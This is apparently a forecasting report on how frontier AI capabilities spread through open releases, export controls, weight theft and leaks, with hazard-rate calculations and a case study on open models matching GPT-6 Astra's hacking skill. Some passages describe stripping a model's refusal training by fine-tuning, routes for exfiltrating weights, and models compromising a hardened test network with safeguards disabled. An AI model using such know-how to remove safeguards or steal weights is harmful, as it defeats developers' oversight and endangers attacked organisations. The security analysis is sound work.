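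The government did not ban open-weight models. On 4 August, officials told the leading companies that its new safety tests would not cover them, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports the same exemption for American-made models. The programme was voluntary, so the exemption had little direct effect on publishers. It was more useful as a sign of the administration's position. In November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

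The same article says that the American government is still considering tougher action against Chinese models. A ban on using them in America would hurt their developers' sales and might discourage publication, but it could not remove the files from servers elsewhere. A licensing rule for American weights would face a legal obstacle, because the constitution protects speech and it is unclear whether American law treats weights as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

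China is the larger uncertainty. In July officials discussed limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds:

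- training took at least 10^26 calculations
- the model has at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights)
- the model ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk notes that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, while four had passed the second. The third could cover almost any leading model, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and one narrow ranking may be enough. The draft also bans the export of some tools for attacking critical systems, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI-assisted vulnerability discovery among the technologies that would need a licence. These rules are therefore more likely to restrict hacking ability than general ability.

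Several details suggest that open releases will continue. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports could get automatic licences. Exporters must already register, but ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster claimed within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly. The best evidence is that Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 19 days after the proposal.

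Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. Until the rules are final, developers have a reason to publish quickly, because weights published before then stay outside the controls. Afterwards, they may have a reason to hold weights back. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that selling access through an API would remain free of the controls, so a Chinese company facing a long wait for a licence to publish weights could sell the service instead. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as a demonstration that Beijing can stop open releases, not a decision to stop them. That seems right for 2026, but a forecast that runs to the end of 2027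 should allow perhaps a one-in-five chance that Beijing blocks the release of the strongest models.

The European Union regulates open models but doesn't forbid them. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of openly licensed general-purpose models from some of the documentation that others must provide. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has it. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about twice that many calculations, so some of the strongest open models probably fall under the stricter rules. These duties make publishing in Europe more expensive, but they have little effect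 on whether a Chinese or American company publishes.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Anyone who downloads published weights has a complete copy on their own machine, which works offline and sends no report to the developer. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, the hosting company Umans began serving it to customers the same day. Moonshot had not briefed the company, and Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* states that it had only the public download. If Moonshot had deleted its page that evening, Umans would still have had its copy.

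A licence can restrain a company that stands to lose from a lawsuit, but not a criminal. Governments still have some influence over the other things people need to use the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips that run the largest models are an obvious chokepoint.

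Safeguards weaken for a similar reason. The filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a paid service work outside the model, so they aren't included in the download. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is included, but anyone who has the weights can wear it away with further training, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 Chat showed. Leaving dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot did, should last longer, because the user then has to teach the model the skill rather than just remove its refusals. K3.1 Pro's scores show the limit of this method, since a model that is very good at programming already has much of what hacking requires.

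Many users want weights published because the developer then loses control over them. A business that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines can keep using it despite an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. It can also keep confidential data in-house and adapt the model to its work. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Researchers can examine downloaded weights directly, which a paid service doesn't allow, and defenders outside schemes such as Project Glasswing can get a capable model without asking permission. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that competition from open models makes it harder for a government or a few companies to control access to information.

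Attackers get the same benefits. CrowdStrike, a security firm cited by Ding and Anderson, found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries more about biology, where a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn published science into a weapon. People disagree about publishing partly because they have different dangers in mind. Defenders can patch a software flaw much faster than they can protect a population from a new disease, so the case for publishing is much weaker for a model with serious biological skill. Developers who accept this may withhold such a model but publish most of their others.

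### What a download does not give

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. At full precision, with two bytes each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot compressed most of them to that size, and the files take 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The whole model has to fit in fast memory close to the processors, or it runs very slowly.

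vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for K3. With 16, it produces 118 tokens a second for each user, or 370 with a method that drafts several tokens ahead, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Mozilla's serving configuration lists 64 or more accelerators, a figure that matches Moonshot's own advice in Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3*. The numbers answer different questions. Eight chips are enough to run the model at all, while 64 let a company serve many customers efficiently. Amazon's Ergo is smaller, with 1.1 trillion parameters, and runs on four GB300s, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

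Who can meet these requirements is partly a matter of judgment.

| Who | On their own machines | By renting |
|---|---|---|
| States with an AI or intelligence programme | Yes, including many copies at once | Seldom necessary |
| Large firms and cloud companies | Yes | Yes |
| Small firms and universities | Some, for one copy | Yes |
| Criminal groups | Few | Yes, for short periods, if they can hide who they are |
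| Individuals | Smaller models, or large ones very slowly | As customers of a hosting company |

Renting the hardware lowers the barrier. At an assumed price of $5 an hour for each GB300, eight of them cost about $6,700 for a week. A criminal group could afford that, and a week may be enough to search a target's software for flaws. Staying anonymous would be harder, since cloud companies can check identities and close accounts. A customer who only buys answers from a hosting company pays far less, but the host can see the requests. One user on Hugging Face has described how a hobbyist might run K3 at home with about 1.5 terabytes of ordinary computer memory, spread over 24 modules in the kind of server sold second-hand. Nobody has confirmed that the plan works, and ordinary memory is much slower than a GB300's.

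Lack of skill is also a barrier. In Mozilla's survey, developers put open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and Mozilla attributes the gap to poor tools rather than weak models. This barrier holds back a small company more than an intelligence agency.

Smaller open models reach a given capability later than larger ones. On 1 September 2026, the best open model that fitted on one server was 10 points behind the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fitted on one chip was 23 points behind. Forecasts about what individuals can run should therefore assume a longer lag than forecasts about what they can download. Mozilla's price data allow a rough estimate of the difference. The price of using the cheapest model of GPT-4's class fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. If hardware needs fell at that rate, a capability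 that takes eight chips today would fit on one in 1.9 years. The real wait may be longer, because cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices without making models smaller.

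## Estimating the chance of theft or leaks

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can get those weights only through theft or a leak. Other things can be stolen or leaked too, but most are worth much less to the taker than the weights.

### What there is to take

| What leaves | What the taker gains | What it still needs | How long the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished capability, with no monitoring | Chips to run the model | Until an equal model is available elsewhere |
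| Training methods | Fewer failed experiments | Chips, data and staff for its own training run | Until rivals work the methods out, often months |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Better computing later on | Factories, suppliers and engineers | Perhaps one or two hardware generations |
| Use of a restricted model | Answers | Nothing | Until the developer cuts off access |

Besides chips, a thief who has the weights needs a description of the model's architecture, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to infer it from them.

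The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is too high for the closest rivals. If a Chinese laboratory is four to seven months behind, stealing a new model saves it about that much time. Theft saves years only for those who could not have trained such a model, such as a criminal group or a country without large data centres. The weights also don't show how to build the next model, so a thief who gets only the weights falls behind again, although they can train the stolen model further.

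Methods are easier to steal than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. But a stolen method often saves little time. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI's o1 preview, so a perfect description of o1's training would have saved it less than four months.

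### The cases that have become public

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Hobbyists soon had the smaller versions running on laptops, and Meta could not get the copies back. That July Meta publicly released the next version, Llama 2.

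In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face that came close to GPT-4 on some tests. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

Neither case involved a break-in, because the people who leaked the files, or someone close to them, had received copies legitimately. RAND describes the two as "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true, but a forecasting question about "theft or leaks" that doesn't define those terms would resolve differently depending on which source the judge had read.

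No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's closed weights had become public by early December 2026. The nearest case is Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, which attackers breached twice in October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they obtained customers' billing information, datasets and other AI-related data. The Russian business outlet Инк and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, both report that the company's notice also lists model weights. Fireworks mostly offers open models, so the weights may be from versions that customers had adapted for themselves. None of these reports mentions a frontier developer's closed model.

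The best-documented theft is of data-centre technology. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account for almost a year, starting in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Meanwhile, he was talking to one Chinese start-up about a senior job, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, almost 22 months after he began copying the files.

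In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The US government then imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case is good evidence that an insider can take secrets for a year, but it does little to show that the secrets helped anyone, because the court reports describe Zhisuan's plan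 but no working platform.

Two cases from 2026 concern methods and code. On 13 October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The charge is so far unproven, and such a device would pick up plans and methods, not weights. In September, Mistral denied a new breach after someone offered its code for sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) notes that the code looked much like material from a leak in May.

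A handful of outsiders in a private chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group used information from an earlier breach at another company to help guess where to find the model, and that it had been using the model regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond its outside vendors or affected its own systems (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*).

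David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that if a random online forum had gained access to the model, China already had too. This is a guess, but a reasonable one about use of the model, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and any of them could be careless or open to a bribe. It doesn't follow that anyone has stolen the weights, which the partners never received. Strictly speaking, use of the model was confined to Anthropic and its chosen users for less than a day, but as far as anyone outside knows, the weights have never been stolen or leaked.

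### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and rated how feasible each method was for each class. They then defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker, and assigned each protection to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the levels by the attackers each should stop.

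| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as large intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

A forecaster can use the scale to judge which attackers could succeed, but not to estimate how often they will. RAND's feasibility ratings cover a single attempt at one step of an attack on an average technology company, but an attacker needs several steps to work and may try many times. The ratings are also less reliable for states, the attackers that matter most, because the experts agreed much less about them than about criminals.

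Public estimates of developers' security have changed little since 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a policy paper from July 2025, stated that no company met SL3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relies on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes a named critic, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

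Anthropic's stated aims are consistent with this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list does not include states that design an attack specifically for Anthropic. So a careful forecaster should assume that a leading intelligence agency could steal a frontier model if it made this a priority, and should be unsure whether a determined insider could.

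The most useful protections reduce the number of copies and the number of people who can read them. Most staff need to run a model but not copy its file, so a company can give them an interface that only lets them run it. Larger files also take longer to steal. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and if a developer limited its network's outgoing data to one gigabyte an hour, copying out a file of that size would take at least 65 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a model's outgoing answers for hidden data, so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

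These limits don't protect methods, which are small and partly kept in people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing secrets up so that few employees know a complete method. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anybody with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. The company has since begun to tighten security, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

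Commercial pressure limits how far developers will tighten security. A company that sells its model online can't disconnect the machines that run it from the internet, and it has to trust cloud providers, contractors and software suppliers. Rosen expects stronger isolation to slow the work of improving models. Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, SL4 will come late, and probably only if a government demands it or helps pay for it.

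### How much time Soviet spies saved

The Soviet atomic project is the best-studied case of a rival that stole a leader's methods and still had to build everything itself. The physicist Klaus Fuchs joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 as a member of the British team. In June 1945, before the first American test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, having earlier passed on information about enriching uranium. Other spies supplied overlapping material, so nobody can tell how much his information alone contributed.

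In 1951 a committee of the US Congress judged that espionage had advanced the Soviet atomic programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that espionage saved about two to three years. Soviet physicists had a better design of their own, but they copied the American one for their first bomb because it was sure to work. They tested their own design in September 1951, two years after the copy, and that gap is a partial check on both estimates.

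Fuchs could send information but not plutonium, so the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium, and put hundreds of thousands of people to work, mostly in mining. Its production reactor started only in June 1948, three years after Fuchs had described the bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, reportedly estimated that some 100 tonnes of uranium that the Soviet Union had seized in Germany saved about a year, nearly as much as the lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying. The physicists also spent some of the time that the secrets saved on checking what the spies sent, partly because it might have been false.

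The all-out Soviet effort to build an atomic bomb lasted four years, from August 1945 to August 1949. If espionage saved 18 months to three years, the work would otherwise have taken five and a half to seven years, a saving of 27% to 43%. At the same rate, a follower that needed eight months to match a model unaided would save two to three and a half months. This is only one case, but the range is a sensible ceiling for the share of time that stolen training methods would save. AI companies already know most of what their rivals know, so they have less to learn from theft than Soviet physicists did in 1945, when they had never seen a bomb work.

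The comparison does not hold for stolen weights. A thief who has them does not need the equivalent of the reactor and the mines, and many governments and companies already have enough chips to run a large model.

### Turning no known thefts into a rate

A record without any events still limits how common the event can be. Suppose each developer loses its weights at a constant hazard rate λ. The chance of seeing no theft in n developer-years is e^(−λn). The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

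e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the weights of their leading models closed throughout 2023 to 2026. That makes three developers over four years, or 12 developer-years, with no publicly confirmed theft. The upper bound is 3/12, or 0.25 thefts a year for each developer. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the three has its weights stolen in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. Four years without a publicly confirmed theft therefore don't rule out a better-than-even chance of one next year.

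Adding more companies to the list doesn't lower the bound for the whole group, which depends only on how many years the record covers. With ten developers, n would be 40 and the bound for each would fall to 0.075 a year, but the total for all ten would still be 0.75.

A forecast needs a best guess as well as an upper bound. When no events have occurred, a common method is to count half an event, which gives 0.5/12, or about 4% a year for each developer and 12% for at least one of the three. The result depends on the choice of one half, so anywhere from 5% to 20% a year for the group would be defensible.

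The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that a theft would have become known. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If only one theft in five becomes public, the bound for each developer rises from 0.25 to 1.25 a year, which rules out almost nothing. If every theft stayed hidden as long as Ding's did, the last 22 months of the record would show no thefts even if some had occurred. Leaving those months out reduces n from 12 to 6.5 and raises the bound from 0.25 to 0.46.

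The rate probably isn't constant either. Frontier models were commercial assets in 2023, but by 2026 governments were treating some as weapons. If the rate doubled every year from 2023, the same empty record would be consistent with a rate as high as 1.07 for each developer in 2027, more than four times the simple bound. Better security lowers the rate, but public evidence suggests that protection has changed less than the value of the models. The developers' risks are also linked, because one breached supplier can expose several customers at once. The attack on Fireworks affected Uber, Notion and the coding tool Cursor.

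Undetected thefts matter more for some questions than for others. Someone who wants to know whether a foreign government secretly has a model should treat the empty record as almost no evidence, start from the security levels, and accept that nobody may ever be able to score the forecast. For a question about what the public can download, an undetected theft counts only if the thief later publishes the weights. An intelligence agency has good reasons not to, because publishing them would reveal the theft and give everyone else the model. If a quarter of publicly known thefts ended with the weights online, which is a guess, the 12% above would become about 3% a year.

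That 3% applies to weights that stay on machines the developer controls. Models from Meta and Mistral leaked after the companies shared the files with others, in Meta's case within about a week. When a developer gives copies to customers or researchers, a forecaster should expect a leak within months unless there are few recipients and the developer can trace each copy.

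## Combining the estimates into a probability

The estimates for the four routes come in different units: a lag in months for replication and distillation, the share of developers that publish for open release, and a chance per year for theft. A forecaster can combine them by converting each into a hazard rate, the rate at which a capability that is still confined would spread by that route.

### From rates to a probability

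Suppose the total hazard rate is h a year. Divide the year into n short periods, and the capability stays confined through each one with probability 1 − h/n. It stays confined through all of them with probability (1 − h/n)^n, which approaches e^(−h) as the periods get shorter. Over t years, the chance that confinement lasts is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

where h is the sum of the routes' rates. The rates add up because a capability has to survive every route, and exp(−h₁t) × exp(−h₂t) equals exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t). The formula assumes that the rates stay constant and that the routes are independent, so that an event on one route doesn't change the rate on another. Neither assumption is quite true of AI.

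A median lag can be converted into a rate, r. If followers match half of all capabilities within m years, then exp(−rm) = ½, so r = ln 2 / m.

### A worked example

These inputs are illustrative:

- Followers match the capability at a median of 6 months, a rate of 0.693 / 0.5 = 1.39 a year.
- Of the followers that match it, 70% publish their weights, so open release contributes 0.7 × 1.39 = 0.97 a year.
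- Leaks that put the weights online add 0.05 a year.

The total is h = 1.02 per year. A rate, unlike a probability, can be above 1, and this one corresponds to a chance of about 8% in any given month. The chance that no public copy exists is exp(−0.51), or 60%, after six months and exp(−1.02), or 36%, after twelve.

The probability that a second developer has the capability needs a separate calculation, because it doesn't depend on what that developer does with its weights. Excluding leaks, the rate is 1.39.

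| Time since the capability appeared | No public copy, 70% publish | No public copy, 20% publish | No second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 92% | 71% |
| 6 months | 60% | 85% | 50% |
| 12 months | 36% | 72% | 25% |

The last column is probably too high for a frontier developer, whose closest rival is faster than the typical follower. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its capabilities index for roughly a year, but the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted only a little over three months. These leads are a rough guide to when a rival catches up, because a lead also ends when the leader's own next model scores higher. If the median time for a second developer to catch up were three months, the chance that none had the capability would be 25% after six months and 6% after twelve.

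To find out which input deserves the most work, vary one at a time and leave the others alone.

| Input | Range tried | No public copy after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Share of followers that publish | 20% to 90% | 72% to 27% |
| Median time to match | 4 to 9 months | 22% to 50% |
| Leaks that reach the public | 0.01 to 0.20 a year | 38% to 31% |

The share of followers that publish their weights matters most, so estimating it deserves more effort than refining the lag. Which estimate matters most can change with the case. For example, if the nearest followers are all companies that publish everything, the share can't vary much and the timing becomes the main uncertainty.

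Multiplying the matching rate by 70% also assumes that whenever one follower keeps its weights private, another is on its way. If there is only one follower, the chance of no public copy after twelve months is (1 − 0.7 × 0.75) × exp(−0.05), or 45% instead of 36%, because no other follower can release a copy if that one doesn't. The first assumption fits general ability in 2026, when several developers are a few months behind, while the second fits a capability that only one other company is trying to build.

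### Errors that change the answer

People often fail to compound risk over time, as many of the nuclear forecasters did. Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts people use instead, which are adding the yearly risks and averaging them. For a 1% annual risk over a century, compounding gives 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%, while adding gives 100% and averaging gives 1%. In the worked example, the monthly chance of a public copy is 8.2%, which compounds to 64% over a year. Adding the monthly chances would give 98%, and averaging them would give 8%.

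The routes overlap, so it is easy to count one twice. The example gives distillation no separate rate because it is one of the ways followers reach the six-month median. A less obvious mistake is to take the six months from measurements of open-weight models. Those lags describe models whose developers chose to publish, so multiplying by 70% discounts for that choice again. Without the second discount, h would be 1.44 and the twelve-month figure 24% instead of 36%.

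A single order from Beijing could stop several followers from publishing, so their decisions are not independent. If the chance of a ban is one in five, as before, and 85% of followers publish without a ban and 10% with one, the average is still 70%. But the chance of no public copy after twelve months is 29% without the ban and 83% with it, which averages to 40%, whereas using the 70% average directly gives 36%. After 24 months the difference is larger, 21% against 13%. A forecaster should therefore calculate the probability for each scenario and then average, because averaging the rates first makes long confinement look too unlikely.

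Matching and publishing can also depend on each other. A developer can match a dangerous skill but publish a model that lacks part of it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But one company's restraint does little to stop the skill from spreading if a competitor doesn't share it. On Moonshot's own exploit test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% and the restricted Kimi scored 81.0%, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

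A constant rate assumes that a follower could catch up instantly, but followers need time to train, test and publish a model. In the worked example, the constant rate gives a 16% chance of a public copy within two months. One way to correct this is to add a minimum delay. The figures below assume that no follower can publish in the first two months, and keep the median time to match at six months.

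| Time since the capability appeared | Constant rate | Two-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 84% | 99% |
| 3 months | 77% | 87% |
| 6 months | 60% | 60% |
| 12 months | 36% | 28% |

The constant rate overstates the chance of confinement ending early on and understates it later. Correcting for this makes no difference for a question with a deadline about six months away.

Straight-line forecasts fail when the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two before, with the break in April 2024. Extending the earlier line would have predicted about half the progress that followed. Open-weight models stayed within months of the leaders throughout, so they must have sped up as well, and the old line would have put their arrival at any given score much too late. According to Epoch AI,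 the frontier has followed a straight line again since September 2024. That line is a fair basis for forecasting the next few months but a poor one for forecasting 2029.

### When will an open-weight model match GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that the company built the public version to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. Adding the general lag of four months to the release date gives January 2027. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured a longer lag for hacking skill, which points to March or April.

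Before refining these dates, a forecaster should check whether the event has already happened. It has on one general measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to kv.by, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and only Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored higher. Astra therefore scored no higher than Kimi. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 62 days after Astra's launch, so a December forecast of a general match in January would already have been out of date by this measure.

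Results on single tests are less consistent. In Moonshot's results, as Metro Libre reports them, Kimi beats Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. OpenAI's figure for Astra is almost the same, 57.7%, so that lead looks real. On Agents' Last Exam, Moonshot gives Kimi 43.2% and Astra 41.8%, but OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra. The same model's score can differ by 17.5 points depending on who runs the test and how, which is enough to reverse the ranking. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* also cautioned in October that nobody had independently checked Moonshot's results.

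When OpenAI launched Astra, a second developer already had a model of about the same general ability. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reported at the launch that Artificial Analysis rated Astra about as smart as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier.

In hacking, by contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides independent evidence from a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to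 Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Nobody has published a result for an open-weight model on Zero Energy. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores slightly below Sol on exploits, so it would probably fail. But the test was easier than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services directly, and no security team was there to respond. So a somewhat weaker model might also pass.

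An unresolved question might read, "By 30 June 2027, will anyone have published the weights of a model that solves Zero Energy in a test by AISI?" AISI expects to test models from other laboratories but hasn't promised to include open-weight ones, so the question needs a rule for how it resolves if AISI tests none.

Open models' ExploitBench scores rose from 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in June to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August and 74.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A line through the first and last scores reaches Astra's 100% around 10 January 2027, and a line through the last two reaches it in mid-February. Both dates are weak estimates of when an open model will match Astra, because the scores come from three different testers and 100% is the top of the scale, so a model that reached it could still be well below Astra.

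The hazard method gives a slower forecast. Its inputs are judgments, and someone else could reasonably choose others.

1. Start from the cyber lag of about 6.5 months. It comes from open models, so there is no further discount for publishing in normal conditions.
2. Add two months because followers can't train on Astra's hacking skill while the public version refuses such work. The median is then 8.5 months after launch, in the middle of May.
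3. Three months had passed by 3 December without a known match, which leaves 5.5 months and a rate of 0.693 / 0.458 = 1.51 a year from that date.
4. Add 0.05 for leaks.
5. Allow a one-in-five chance that Beijing blocks the strongest releases, in which case the rate in step 3 falls to a fifth.

| Deadline | Chance of an open-weight match for Astra's hacking skill |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | 34% |
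| 30 June 2027 | 51% |
| 31 December 2027 | 71% |

The lag in step 1 is an average or a single reading, and individual cases vary much more. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. If the same range applies to Astra, a Chinese model would match it between January and November 2027. The probability for June also depends on the median in step 2. It rises to 65% if the median is 6.5 months instead of 8.5, and falls to 37% if the median is 12 months. The chance for June is therefore about even, but confidence in that estimate should be low.

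There are good arguments for moving the estimate either way. Kimi K3.1 Pro already matches Astra on a general index, and GLM-5.3 made its large gain over GLM-5.2 in two months through post-training alone. This suggests that a determined developer could close the rest of the gap quickly. But Moonshot has chosen to limit this skill, and China's draft export rules single it out. This second argument is somewhat weaker for a deadline as late as December 2027, because only one developer would have to ignore such limits.

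### Updating when a follower appears

Once a follower has matched the capability, the forecast no longer depends on the matching rate but on what that follower does next. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported on 24 October 2026 that Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Given Moonshot's record, the main risk was that Beijing, which had proposed its export rules eight days earlier, would intervene. The probability of a public download by mid-November should have jumped to about 90% on 24 October, regardless of the average lag.

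If the second developer to reach a capability never releases its models for download, a forecast about a second developer resolves at once, while a forecast about public copies changes much less. Suppose a new Claude model solved Zero Energy. OpenAI would no longer be the only developer known to have the capability, but the public still couldn't download a model that has it. The chance of a public copy would rise a little, because a second success makes the skill look easier to reproduce. It would rise more if Anthropic sold the model without blocking such work, since other developers could then train their own models on its outputs.

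The time at which the first follower appears, or fails to, is also evidence about the rate itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that followers are fast, with a median of four months, or slow, with a median of twelve. After six months without a match, the chance of seeing nothing was 0.5^(6/4), or 35%, if they are fast, and 0.5^(6/12), or 71%, if they are slow. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are fast drops from one half to

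0.35 / (0.35 + 0.71) = 33%

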